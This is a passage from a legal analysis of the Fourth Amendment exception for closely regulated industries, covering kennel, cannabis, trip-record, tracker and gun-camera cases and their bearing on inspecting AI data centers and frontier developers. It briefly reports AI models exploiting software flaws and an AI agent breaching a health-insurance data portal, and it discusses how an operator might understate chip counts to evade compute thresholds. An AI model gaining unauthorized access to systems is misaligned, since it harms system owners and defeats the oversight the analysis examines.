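Hartz considered boarding and training kennels separately from breeders and pet shops, because customers own the dogs and can take them elsewhere if the kennel treats them badly. He found 34 states that regulated pet businesses, but only 20 that regulated boarding or training kennels. Just nine of those allowed routine warrantless inspections without notice, compared with the 38 state laws the Supreme Court had counted for junkyards.

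He was also stricter than the Ninth Circuit about why inspectors needed to enter without a warrant. The state needed evidence from practice that it could enforce its rules effectively only through surprise warrantless inspections, not just the possibility that a kennel could hide violations while an inspector sought a warrant.

The case went back to the trial court, and Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for the couple on June 11, 2025, after a one-day trial. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025) reproduces her opinion. She found that Kansas's detailed regulation of kennels favored the state but that the other criteria did not. The state had inspected such kennels without warrants for only 34 years, few other states did so, and Kansas conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous.

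Vratil added that the inspections would have been unreasonable even if kennels were closely regulated. When Kansas began regulating boarding kennels, the attorney general's office and the livestock commissioner both opposed it because they saw no demonstrated need. Inspectors had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never done so for a routine inspection. Getting a search warrant in Kansas could take 15 minutes or less, and serious neglect is hard to hide that quickly.

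Vratil found that the inspection rules gave owners enough notice to satisfy that part of the Burger test. The rules based the time between inspections on a kennel's record, such as 15 to 24 months after three passed inspections, and limited visits to weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. unless both sides agreed otherwise. The state still lost, so even a carefully limited inspection law does not make an ordinary trade closely regulated.

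Vratil also held that the consent clause did not justify the inspections, because Kansas could not make a license depend on accepting unconstitutional searches. She permanently barred the state from making routine, unannounced inspections of these kennels without a warrant. The state could still inspect before issuing a first license, after a complaint, with a warrant, or with genuine consent.

### Cannabis shops in New York

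A New York trial court ruled against the state's cannabis inspections in January 2025, but an appeals court reversed that decision in June 2026. New York had legalized recreational marijuana in 2021 and required shops to get a license. Five shops licensed to sell hemp, which is cannabis with very little of the intoxicating chemical THC, complained about warrantless raids. At one Manhattan shop, 15 to 20 armed officers accompanied an inspector from the state's Office of Cannabis Management. The inspector searched the basement and locked cabinets and took goods the shop valued at $100,000.

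Marcelle (2025), in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*, had no doubt that hemp and marijuana sales were closely regulated, even though legal marijuana shops were new. He treated sales of intoxicants as a typical case for the exception. He still temporarily halted warrantless inspections of the shops, because he thought the law did not limit inspectors enough and the raids focused too much on crime.

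The Appellate Division, Third Department, an intermediate appeals court, unanimously lifted the order on June 11, 2026. According to *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd* (Corcoran, 2026), the shops did not seriously dispute that cannabis was closely regulated or that warrantless inspections were necessary, but argued that the law was a poor substitute for a warrant. Corcoran disagreed, counting the limits in the agency's regulations as well as those in the statute. The regulations listed what inspectors could examine and did not let the agency break into locked areas.

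Corcoran rejected only the claim that the law was invalid in all its applications, and did not find that the raids had been lawful. The shops had to take their complaints about particular searches through the agency's own hearings first, because the two sides disagreed about what had happened. According to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches*, the shops' lawyer said they would take the case to New York's highest court.

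Corcoran also differed from the Ninth Circuit on precompliance review. In a footnote, he described it as a general requirement for warrantless administrative searches and suggested that New York already provided it. A shop there that refuses an inspector gets a citation and then a hearing, and it may be able to go to court before any penalty. A legislature that provided precompliance review even for a closely regulated trade would satisfy both courts on this point.

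### Where the criteria pull apart

| Trade | History | Rules for the trade | Similar laws elsewhere | Danger | Closely regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Los Angeles | Disputed | Mostly ordinary, in the majority's view | Cities or counties in at least 41 states | Not inherent | No |
| Massage, California | Regulated for over 30 years | Detailed | Courts in other states upheld similar laws | Not considered separately | Yes |
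| Boarding and training kennels, Kansas | Inspected since 1991 | Detailed | Nine states | Not inherent | No |
| Cannabis and hemp shops, New York | Marijuana sales legal since 2021 | Detailed | Not discussed | Sale of an intoxicant | Yes, with little dispute |

Courts have no fixed way of weighing these criteria. Massage businesses and kennels had been regulated for roughly the same time and in similar detail, but the court in the massage case mainly required that the rules give owners notice, while the court in the kennel case also looked for danger and for similar inspections elsewhere. Hotel inspections had more support in other jurisdictions than kennel inspections did, but the exception still did not cover hotels.

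The appeals courts disagree most clearly about whether an industry must be dangerous for the exception to apply. Hartz counted the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits as treating danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. He reasoned that danger matters because people who do dangerous work are more likely to expect intrusive inspections. This partly reconciles Sotomayor's emphasis on risk with Scalia's emphasis on what owners expect.

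Owens and Hartz also differ about what counts as history and regulation. Owens counted decades of rules about massage, while Hartz looked specifically for a history of warrantless inspections. Like Brennan in the junkyard case, Hartz also refused to count the challenged inspection clause as evidence of close regulation. The Ninth Circuit was less careful and mentioned the ordinance's inspection power among the signs that massage was heavily regulated.

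The result can also depend on how a court defines the industry. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit treated charter fishing as separate from commercial fishing and found that it was not closely regulated. The Eighth Circuit put a rancher's dump truck in the commercial trucking industry, though he used it only for his ranch and was exempt from many trucking rules. Hartz accepted a separate category when the business differs in ways that matter to inspections. A broad definition lets the government rely on the history and dangers of a larger industry, which may not apply to every business in it.

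### The dispute over breadth

Critics think lower courts have turned a narrow exception into a common one. The Institute for Justice lists 18 trades where courts have applied it, including funeral homes, banks, insurance companies, taxidermists, seed producers and convenience stores. But 16 of the 18 decisions it cites are older than *Patel*, so the list mainly shows how broadly courts read the exception before 2015.

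Courts have continued to classify industries as "closely regulated" since Patel. Owens cited later appeals court decisions on precious metals dealers, commercial trucks and gambling machines. That classification does not always make a warrantless inspection lawful. In the precious metals case, the Sixth Circuit found the trade closely regulated but rejected warrantless inspection of all the dealers' books and records, because only one dealer in three years had refused an inspector's request to see them.

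The federal government and seven states supported Los Angeles in *Patel*. The case for a broad exception rests on Scalia's points about notice and surprise, and on the argument that routine inspections may deter violations that nobody would otherwise report. The argument about notice is strongest where the law is specific to the trade and inspectors come regularly, and weaker where a business merely needs a license. When the Ninth Circuit approved inspections of home day-care facilities, it stressed that a license requirement alone does not justify the exception.

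*Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* (Woislaw, 2025) proposes a much narrower rule. Woislaw, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes broad inspection powers, would allow warrantless searches only of businesses that were subject to them in 1791 and of inherently dangerous businesses with no historical counterpart, such as a munitions factory. He worries that legislatures could otherwise regulate the Fourth Amendment "out of existence." His article praised the cannabis ruling that the appeals court later reversed, but his proposal does not depend on that ruling.

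### A new and dangerous industry

The criteria conflict most when an industry is both new and dangerous. Such an industry has no history of inspections, and the first state to regulate it cannot point to similar laws elsewhere. The second problem would be smaller for a federal law, because Hartz accepted similar inspections by either the federal government or most states as evidence.

An industry's danger can partly make up for its lack of a history of regulation. Hartz relied on the nuclear power example from the mining case to conclude that an industry presenting a "substantial new threat" could be closely regulated without any such history. But neither the Kansas nor the New York case involved such an industry, because kennels were not dangerous and selling cannabis resembled selling liquor.

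Danger alone probably does not bring an industry within the exception, because the owner of a dangerous but unregulated business has no reason to expect inspections. A legislature would therefore need to write detailed rules for the industry as well as an inspection clause.

The government would also need evidence. Vratil asked whether kennels had been a new industry when Kansas began regulating them, not whether the business had grown since. She rejected general warnings about disease and neglect because the state had not connected those risks to failed inspections, and because similar concerns could make almost any industry closely regulated. Even Woislaw's rule would allow warrantless inspections of some new industries, but he would require more than a legislature's decision to single out a trade. The Supreme Court deferred more to Congress in the mining case, treating its decision to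 put quarries under the mine safety law as equivalent to a finding that they were dangerous.

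## Can the government demand records or constant monitoring instead of entry?

A regulator that wants to know how much computing went into an AI model may not have to enter the data center. It can order the company to hand over records, require regular reports, or make the operator install a device that records what the machines are doing. Courts require less justification from an agency that demands particular records than from one that wants to enter a building. They disagree about demands for everything a company holds on its customers and about devices that report to the government around the clock.

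### Subpoenas for particular records

The lenient standard for administrative subpoenas comes from *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The official who enforced the federal minimum wage law had demanded records from newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered them and whether they had obeyed it. The publishers argued that he first had to show it covered them. The Supreme Court ruled for the official. Nobody had entered the publishers' offices, so he did not need probable cause to believe they had broken the law. It was enough that Congress had authorized the investigation, the records were relevant to it, and the demand was not too broad or vague.

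In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to change some of their business practices, and later told them to report how they were complying. The Court held that an agency may ask for information just to make sure that a company is obeying the law. Even a request made out of "official curiosity" could be lawful if it met three conditions:

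1. The agency has authority to make the inquiry.
2. The demand is not too indefinite.
3. The information is reasonably relevant.

The warrant rule from *Barlow's* did not change this standard. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984), a Labor Department official served a subpoena for wage records at a motel and restaurant in North Dakota. A trial judge thought the official needed a warrant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because he had entered only the public lobby and the subpoena did not let him go further. As Brookins, Unikowsky and Marshall note in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the employer could still contest the subpoena before facing any penalty.

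No court has applied these cases to AI training. Suppose a statute imposed duties on developers whose training runs passed 10^26 operations and gave an agency subpoena power. The agency could probably get a chip inventory easily, because the number of chips bears directly on the amount of computing. It could probably also get logs showing which chips a particular run used and for how long. The operator would have a better objection to a demand for every log it holds, since most would have nothing to do with large training runs.

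A subpoena for model weights would be harder to justify. To estimate training compute, the agency needs the number of weights, not their values. A common rule of thumb for many language models is six operations per weight per token (a small piece of text) in the training data. A model with 10^12 weights that trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens would have used about 10^26 operations. The developer could offer those two numbers and ask a court to reject the demand for the weights as irrelevant. If the agency wanted to test the model for dangerous abilities, the weights would be relevant, but the developer could still ask the agency to run the tests on the developer's machines so that no copy left the building.

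### What paper cannot verify

A subpoena gets the agency only the records that a company admits to having, so a company could hide a training run by leaving chips off its inventory. Suppose a hall holds 20,000 chips, enough to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. If the inventory lists only 16,000, the total over the same period appears to be about 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

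The agency could check the list against other companies' records, such as the chip seller's invoices and the electricity bills. This would make it riskier to submit a false list, but invoices show only that a company bought chips, not where it put them or what they computed. Whoever controls the machines may also be able to alter the usage logs. To resolve these doubts, someone has to count the chips, or the logs have to come from a device that the operator cannot easily tamper with.

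### Regular reports

An agency that imposes a reporting duty doesn't have to issue a new subpoena each time it wants information. The main Supreme Court decision on such duties is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations required banks to keep copies of checks and other records, and to report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks, a customer and a civil liberties group argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment.

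The Court upheld the rules 6–3. It held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government still needed legal process, such as a subpoena, to see them. The reports did go to the government, but the Court found them reasonable because they covered a limited class of large transactions to which the banks were parties. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed but warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal much about a person's activities and beliefs.

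A duty to report each training run above 10^26 operations would resemble the duty to report each cash transaction above $10,000. Both use a numerical threshold and leave most of the company's activity unreported. If the report contained only the developer's name, the dates and the amount of computing, the developer would have a weak Fourth Amendment objection. Requiring a monthly list of every customer's jobs on every chip would be much closer to the extension that worried Powell.

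### Airbnb and the demand for everything

A New York City law required Airbnb and its competitors to hand over data about their users every month. The city wanted the data to find illegal rentals, since New York bans most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless a permanent resident stays there. On January 3, 2019, Judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily blocked the law because it likely violated the Fourth Amendment (Weiss, 2019, *Law requiring Airbnb to turn over detailed data likely violates Fourth Amendment*).

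Engelmayer found that the companies had a privacy interest of their own in their customer records, and that the city had not justified taking records about all local users, most of whom it had no reason to suspect. The city could still subpoena records about particular hosts. His ruling was preliminary, and the case later settled.

Hans examined this kind of dispute in his article a year earlier. The agency regulates the company, but much of the data describes customers, who usually have no part in the case. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may not fight hard for its customers.

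Google, which had an interest in the same problem, filed a brief supporting the motel owners in *Patel*. The majority cited that brief, along with one from the Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, when it refused to treat ordinary licensing rules as close regulation. But *Patel* concerned an officer who asks to see a register at the front desk. The Court did not decide whether a city may require motels to send it the whole register each month.

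### Wheely's trip records

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, now has a case about such a rule. It involves Wheely, a car service that advertises its privacy protections. *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, by Wheely's lawyers Bershteyn, Drylewski and colleagues (2026), describes how New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission gradually expanded its demands for trip records. From 1997, companies like Wheely had to keep pickup records for six months and let officials inspect them during business hours. In 2014 the commission required companies to submit those records regularly, and in 2017 it added drop-offs.

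Companies must now report each month the date, time and place of every pickup and drop-off, along with the driver's and vehicle's license numbers. They can give the place as an address, an intersection, an airport or coordinates precise to about three feet. A company that files a late or inaccurate report can face a penalty of $100 to $500 per violation or lose its license.

The reports do not name passengers, but a trip from a house to a clinic may be enough to identify the passenger. The commission admitted sharing trip data with other government bodies 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant.

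Wheely sued in February 2026 and lost on April 10. Judge Colleen McMahon accepted that Wheely had an interest in keeping its trip data confidential and that the Fourth Amendment therefore applied. But she held that car services were closely regulated and that the rules passed the Burger test. She added that the rules would be lawful even if car services were not closely regulated, because companies could challenge them in state court under a procedure called Article 78. She also rejected claims under the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports.

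On April 23 an appeals judge briefly stopped the city from enforcing the rules against Wheely. On May 28 a panel refused to block enforcement for the rest of the appeal but agreed to hear the case quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Wheely USA, Inc. v. New York* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Wheely has a strong argument that the data do not fit the purpose. The city extended the rules in 2017 mainly to catch tired drivers. Drivers may not carry passengers for more than 10 hours a day, and to check that, the city needs to know when each trip began and ended, but not exactly where. Bershteyn and colleagues add that drivers for the largest app companies have a passenger only about half the time, so they would have to drive for about 20 hours to reach the limit. The commission had conceded that almost none of its drivers worked excessive hours. It said in 2017 that drop-off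 locations would help it confirm that the records were accurate, investigate complaints and support street enforcement. Those are real uses, but the commission could meet most of them by requesting the records of particular trips.

The two sides also disagree about precompliance review, the chance to contest a demand before being punished for refusing it. McMahon thought companies would face no penalties while an Article 78 case was pending. Wheely replies that it could not bring such a case until it had refused to report and the city had cited it, and that fines would accumulate every month in the meantime.

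Brookins and colleagues, writing for the Chamber, object that the review would be meaningless anyway. A company can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena, but a rule that demands all records all the time leaves the judge nothing to narrow. They also argue that the reasoning is circular. If the chance to sue makes the rule constitutional, the company's lawsuit must fail because the company was able to bring it.

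The circularity objection seems right, but a judge could still usefully decide, before the company has to comply, whether the city needs exact drop-off locations to enforce a limit on working hours. That would protect the company only if the judge answered the question, instead of treating the chance to ask it as enough.

If McMahon's ruling stands, a government that wants monthly data from cloud companies could argue that their ordinary right to sue is all the review the Fourth Amendment requires, even if the companies are not closely regulated. If the Second Circuit reverses her on that point, an agency would be safer issuing separate demands that a company can contest one at a time.

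A rule that requires companies to hand over data can also violate the First Amendment. On August 5, 2026, the Second Circuit unanimously struck down a New York City law that made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, contact details and orders. The court held that the law unconstitutionally compelled speech, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Law on Sharing Food Delivery Apps' Data Unconstitutional, Appeals Court Rules* (2026). The law required apps to share data with private businesses, so it is unclear how far the ruling protects a company that must report to a government agency.

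### Trackers on boats and trucks

Some rules make a business install a device that produces new data. The Fifth Circuit set aside one such rule in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023). The Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry, at the owner's expense, a device that continuously tracked their location whether or not they were fishing.

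The court decided the case on the grounds that Congress had not authorized the tracking requirement, and that the agency had not properly answered the privacy objections or weighed the costs against the benefits. It did not decide the Fourth Amendment question, but said the rule "very likely" violated the amendment because charter fishing was not closely regulated. The government had relied on the dangers of overfishing in general, but charter boats took only a small share of the Gulf's catch.

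The First Circuit ruled the other way in *Thompson v. Wilson*. Since 2023, Maine has required lobster boats to carry GPS trackers, following a decision by an interstate fisheries commission. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, objected to being tracked when he uses his boat for personal trips. The court treated lobster fishing as closely regulated and upheld the rule. Thompson then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, No. 25-1105.

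Hutchison, Forys and O'Neill (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Landmark Legal Foundation in Support of Petitioner*, urged the Court to take Thompson's case. They point out that Maine's rule does not stop the state from sharing the tracking data with police. They also think it strange to track a lobsterman under an exception for trades like mining and gun dealing, when the First Circuit itself described the rule's primary purpose as protecting a species of whale. They advocate for Thompson, but they raise a real difficulty about equipment that people use both for regulated work and for other things.

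The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Fifth Circuit ruled mainly on a federal agency's powers, which were not at issue in the case about a Maine regulation. But the judges disagreed about how readily a kind of fishing counts as closely regulated, and in both cases their answer to that question largely determined how they viewed the tracker.

In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit upheld a federal rule requiring most long-distance truckers to use electronic logs that record their driving hours automatically. The rule was a response to drivers' ability to falsify paper logs. The court held that trucking was closely regulated. As Bershteyn and colleagues note, it relied on findings going back to 1935, when a member of Congress described drivers who had to work 18 to 20 hours a day.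 The rule also makes the devices record location less precisely when a driver uses the truck for personal travel, which reduces the problem Thompson complained of.

### Cameras at gun dealers

On August 27, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that makes gun dealers record video of their premises 24 hours a day (*Richards v. Newsom*, majority opinion and partial dissent by Koh and Lee, 2026). The cameras must cover the entrances, gun displays and sales counters, and must record sound indoors. Dealers have to keep the recordings for a year and may not share them freely. Officials generally need a warrant or court order to obtain the recordings, but an official who is already inspecting the premises may look at the system without one, only to check that it complies with the law.

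The dealers argued that a search took place as soon as a camera began recording, even if no official ever watched. None of the three judges accepted this. Koh explained that in *Jones* the police had put the tracker on the car themselves, while California's dealers install and own their cameras. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the search happened when the government acquired the data, not when the company collected it.

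This part of the ruling could apply to any business, because the judges were deciding whether there was a search at all. The close regulation of gun dealing matters to the next question, whether a search is reasonable.

The dealers also argued that the law turned them into agents of the state. Koh answered that an agent must be a willful participant, but the dealers said the state had conscripted them. She added that many gun shops had cameras before the law required them, much as many banks had kept records before Congress required it.

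Koh's answer about willing participation is open to doubt. For searches, the Supreme Court treated government compulsion in *Skinner*, its railroad case, as a reason to regard a private party as the government's agent. Koh used tests from another area of law, for when someone can sue a private party for violating constitutional rights. She said she was only assuming those tests applied, because neither side had questioned it. Another court could therefore find that a business that records under government orders is acting for the government.

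Lee dissented on the inspections. He read the law as letting officials enter a dealer's home at 2 a.m. or on Christmas Day to check a camera, and then watch hours of recordings on the pretext of testing it. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit rejected a law that allowed inspections of home day-care facilities at any time, and he thought that decision controlled this case. He also thought the sound recording violated the First Amendment, because customers would be less willing to talk politics in a gun shop.

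Koh replied that other laws, which the dealers had not challenged, gave officials power to inspect. She added that this law would pass the Burger test anyway, because it limited who could inspect, where, what and why, and because guns are on the premises at all hours. She found that the dealers and their customers feared only that the state might someday misuse the recordings, which was not enough to support their speech claim. Her reading fits the text better, since the law allows access only to an official who is already conducting an inspection. But Lee was right that the law does not specify how much footage an official may watch to confirm that a camera works.

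### Monitoring devices in a data center

These cases suggest that where the data go matters as much as what the device records. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a law could require an operator to run cameras in its server halls and store the footage without that being a search. Most operators probably have cameras already. An official would still need consent, a warrant, a subpoena that the operator could contest, or an exception to watch the footage.

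A network meter measures how much data passes between machines. Large training runs usually produce heavy traffic among many chips, so the readings could help an agency find them. If the operator stores the readings and the agency requests them only when it has questions about a particular run, the arrangement resembles the bank recordkeeping in *California Bankers*. If the meter sends every reading directly to the agency, the agency acquires the data immediately, as happened with the charter boats and Naperville's electricity meters. The agency would then have to show that collecting all the readings is reasonable. A meter that also copied the contents of the traffic would expose tenants' code and data, and would be much harder to defend.

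A reporting chip would record its own activity or send it to the agency. It could report only whether a training run had passed a legal threshold. Even one yes-or-no answer from inside a closed building might count as a search, since courts do not excuse a search just because officials learned little. But a court would more readily find such a report reasonable than a second-by-second log. A chip in a shared data center would also cover work that the law does not regulate, just as a tracker on a boat also covers the owner's pleasure trips. One solution, used in the truckers' logs, is to have the device record less during unregulated work.

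It also matters who installs the device. If officials attach it to the operator's machines to gather information, they probably conduct a search under *Jones*. The operator might also claim that the government had taken its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. California's dealers lost that claim, although they said complying would cost about $17,000. Koh reasoned that they owned the cameras, chose the equipment and had opened their shops to the public. A data center is closed to the public, so an operator would have a better claim if the government put its own equipment there permanently. A law that let the operator buy and own an approved device would mostly avoid this problem, but the agency would then need a way to check that the operator had not tampered with it.

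## Is frontier AI or cloud computing a closely regulated industry today?

As of December 2026, neither frontier AI nor cloud computing is likely to count as closely regulated. Frontier developers face new state laws written for them and growing pressure from the federal government, but no law subjects them to routine government inspections. Cloud operators face even fewer industry-specific rules. No court has ruled on either industry, so any answer must be inferred from the criteria that courts have applied to trades such as hotels and kennels.

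Legal writers have hardly discussed the question. Articles by Lu and by Bernabei and colleagues examine the privacy problems of monitoring AI computing, but neither has a section on the exception for closely regulated industries. The law firm Akerman expected opponents of the Illinois AI law to invoke free speech, due process and interstate commerce, but did not list the Fourth Amendment. The omission makes sense because the law gives officials no power to search anything.

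### What the states require of frontier developers

Only California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is already in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety protocols and gives companies and the public a way to report major incidents to the state, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

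New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois's SB 315 also became law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its filing duty begins on January 1, 2027, and its safety framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

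The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later improvements as well as the original training. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train would cross the line if its developer spent another 3 × 10^25 refining it. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Akerman estimated that perhaps a dozen companies qualify. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must:

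- file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency every year, and pay a fee, before it may develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois
- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident
- send the agency a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
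- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying

None of these duties allows state officials to enter a building. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, but the developer picks the auditor, may forbid copying, and may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The Act mentions such "on-premise review" only as a way to protect secrets. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

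California's law also relies on published documents and reports, not visits. New York's law appears to as well, but its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has more room to add rules. The department has broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that this power covers large AI developers in general, not only those in finance. If the department wrote a rule letting its staff enter premises, a developer could argue that the legislature had authorized only disclosure and reporting.

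John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and finds that all of them center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That may be good policy, but it weakens the argument that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. Mine operators had to meet safety standards that the government wrote, whereas frontier developers write their own frameworks and can face state penalties for not following them.

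### Federal pressure without a federal inspection law

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government examine certain advanced models before release. The review can last up to 30 days and focuses on cybersecurity and national security. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting (HSF Kramer, 2026). By mid-October the government had still not published the framework for these reviews, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The article's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

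In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself.

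Export controls, by contrast, are binding. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which Fable users were US citizens, so it shut off access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models rather than the chips behind them.

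### Can voluntary commitments count as regulation?

A government lawyer could argue that these commitments are voluntary only in name. HSF Kramer makes a similar point about the June order, noting that a developer that declines a review risks sudden export controls. If the exception depends on what a business owner expects, a developer that signs an accord at the White House and hires an auditor by a government deadline has good reason to expect official interest in its work.

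But courts have looked for legal duties when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. Everyone in the trade can learn from a legal duty what the government may demand, and no company can opt out of it. The accord binds only its signatories, and only for as long as they choose. An unpublished review framework is even weaker evidence, because developers cannot learn from it what officials may inspect or when.

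Signing a pledge is closer to consent. A company that invites an auditor in has agreed to that audit on the terms it set, not to an unannounced visit from an official. If such pledges reduced a company's constitutional rights, its lawyers would also have good reason to advise against them.

A promise can become a legal duty, however. From 2028, Illinois can penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. If a developer included its White House commitment to use an outside auditor in that framework, the commitment would be binding. The developer would have to undergo the audit, but it would not have to give the state access to its premises.

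### Existing federal powers to inspect

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense, already lets the President obtain information from any person to carry out the Act. The President can require reports and sworn testimony, and can inspect books, records, and "premises or property." A person who willfully refuses can face up to a year in prison. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 when he ordered AI developers to report large training runs.

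An official could cite section 705 as authority to enter a data center, at least if the visit served the purposes of the Act. But the section does little to show that AI is closely regulated, because it applies to every kind of business. The workplace safety law in *Barlow's* was similarly broad, and the Supreme Court still required a warrant.

Section 705 would also be a poor substitute for a warrant. It requires the President to issue regulations under which officials must, before an inspection, define its scope and purpose and make sure that no agency already has adequate data. But it sets no hours, schedule or rule for choosing sites, so it would probably fail the Burger test even in a closely regulated industry.

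The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is aimed at goods more than buildings. It lets the Commerce Department demand and inspect records, issue subpoenas, and inspect, search or seize items subject to export controls and the vehicles carrying them. The department can also inspect before granting a license and check on goods after they are shipped. Its agents can carry out warrants.

The government might argue that the power to search controlled items extends to advanced chips inside a server hall. But nearly all goods in the United States are subject to the export rules in some way, so this reading would let agents search almost any warehouse or office. A court would probably conclude that Congress did not mean to authorize that without a warrant. In *Colonnade*, the Supreme Court was unwilling to infer a power to break locks even in the liquor trade, which had been subject to inspection for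 centuries.

### The argument that frontier AI already qualifies

The government's best evidence that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry is the danger it poses. The *Patel* majority did not consider hotels inherently dangerous, but frontier AI looks different. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. In November 2026, Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, that June. A hotel becomes dangerous when a guest misuses it, whereas in these incidents the developer's own product broke into the systems.

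Developers have also treated their products as dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model too risky for public release and at first limited it to the government and a few dozen selected organizations. A company that did this would find it awkward to tell a court that its industry poses no unusual risk.

The government could also point to how quickly the law has developed, because a young industry can qualify as closely regulated under the mining case. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Within ten months, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, the President had set up federal reviews, and the Commerce Department had restricted two models. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees a coherent set of rules that brings American regulation closer to the European Union's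 AI Act.

The comparison with junkyards may be the government's best legal argument. The Court found New York's short list of duties for vehicle dismantlers enough to make the business closely regulated. By 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to register, pay a fee, publish a safety framework, file regular risk summaries, report incidents and undergo a yearly audit. It is hard to explain why these duties would not also amount to close regulation.

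Some developers have asked for oversight. Bernabei and colleagues recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify how companies use computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. This shows they expected regulation, but a company can support a law without agreeing to searches the law does not mention.

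### The argument that it does not

Frontier AI has no tradition of official inspections. No American inspector has ever had a routine right to enter a frontier developer's premises, whereas even the Kansas kennels that won their case had been subject to inspections for 34 years. Part of the reason, according to Bernabei and colleagues, is that the military helped invent the internet and space systems, but private companies developed most of modern AI, including 32 of the 35 most significant machine learning systems of 2022.

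The rules are also new and unstable. As of December 2026, only California's are in force. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Colorado repealed an earlier AI law before it took effect. In the mining case, the Court looked for "pervasiveness and regularity." Export controls imposed with 90 minutes' notice and lifted after 18 days are intrusive but not regular.

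The content of the rules matters more than their number. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law makes legally binding what major companies already claimed to do. Ziosi and colleagues add that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. The legislature is still collecting evidence, so it has not decided that officials need to enter buildings.

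The Court's warning in *Patel* about ordinary business regulation applies here too. Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Public companies file regular reports and pay independent auditors every year. If disclosure and a yearly audit made an industry closely regulated, inspectors could claim that every public company was in a closely regulated industry.

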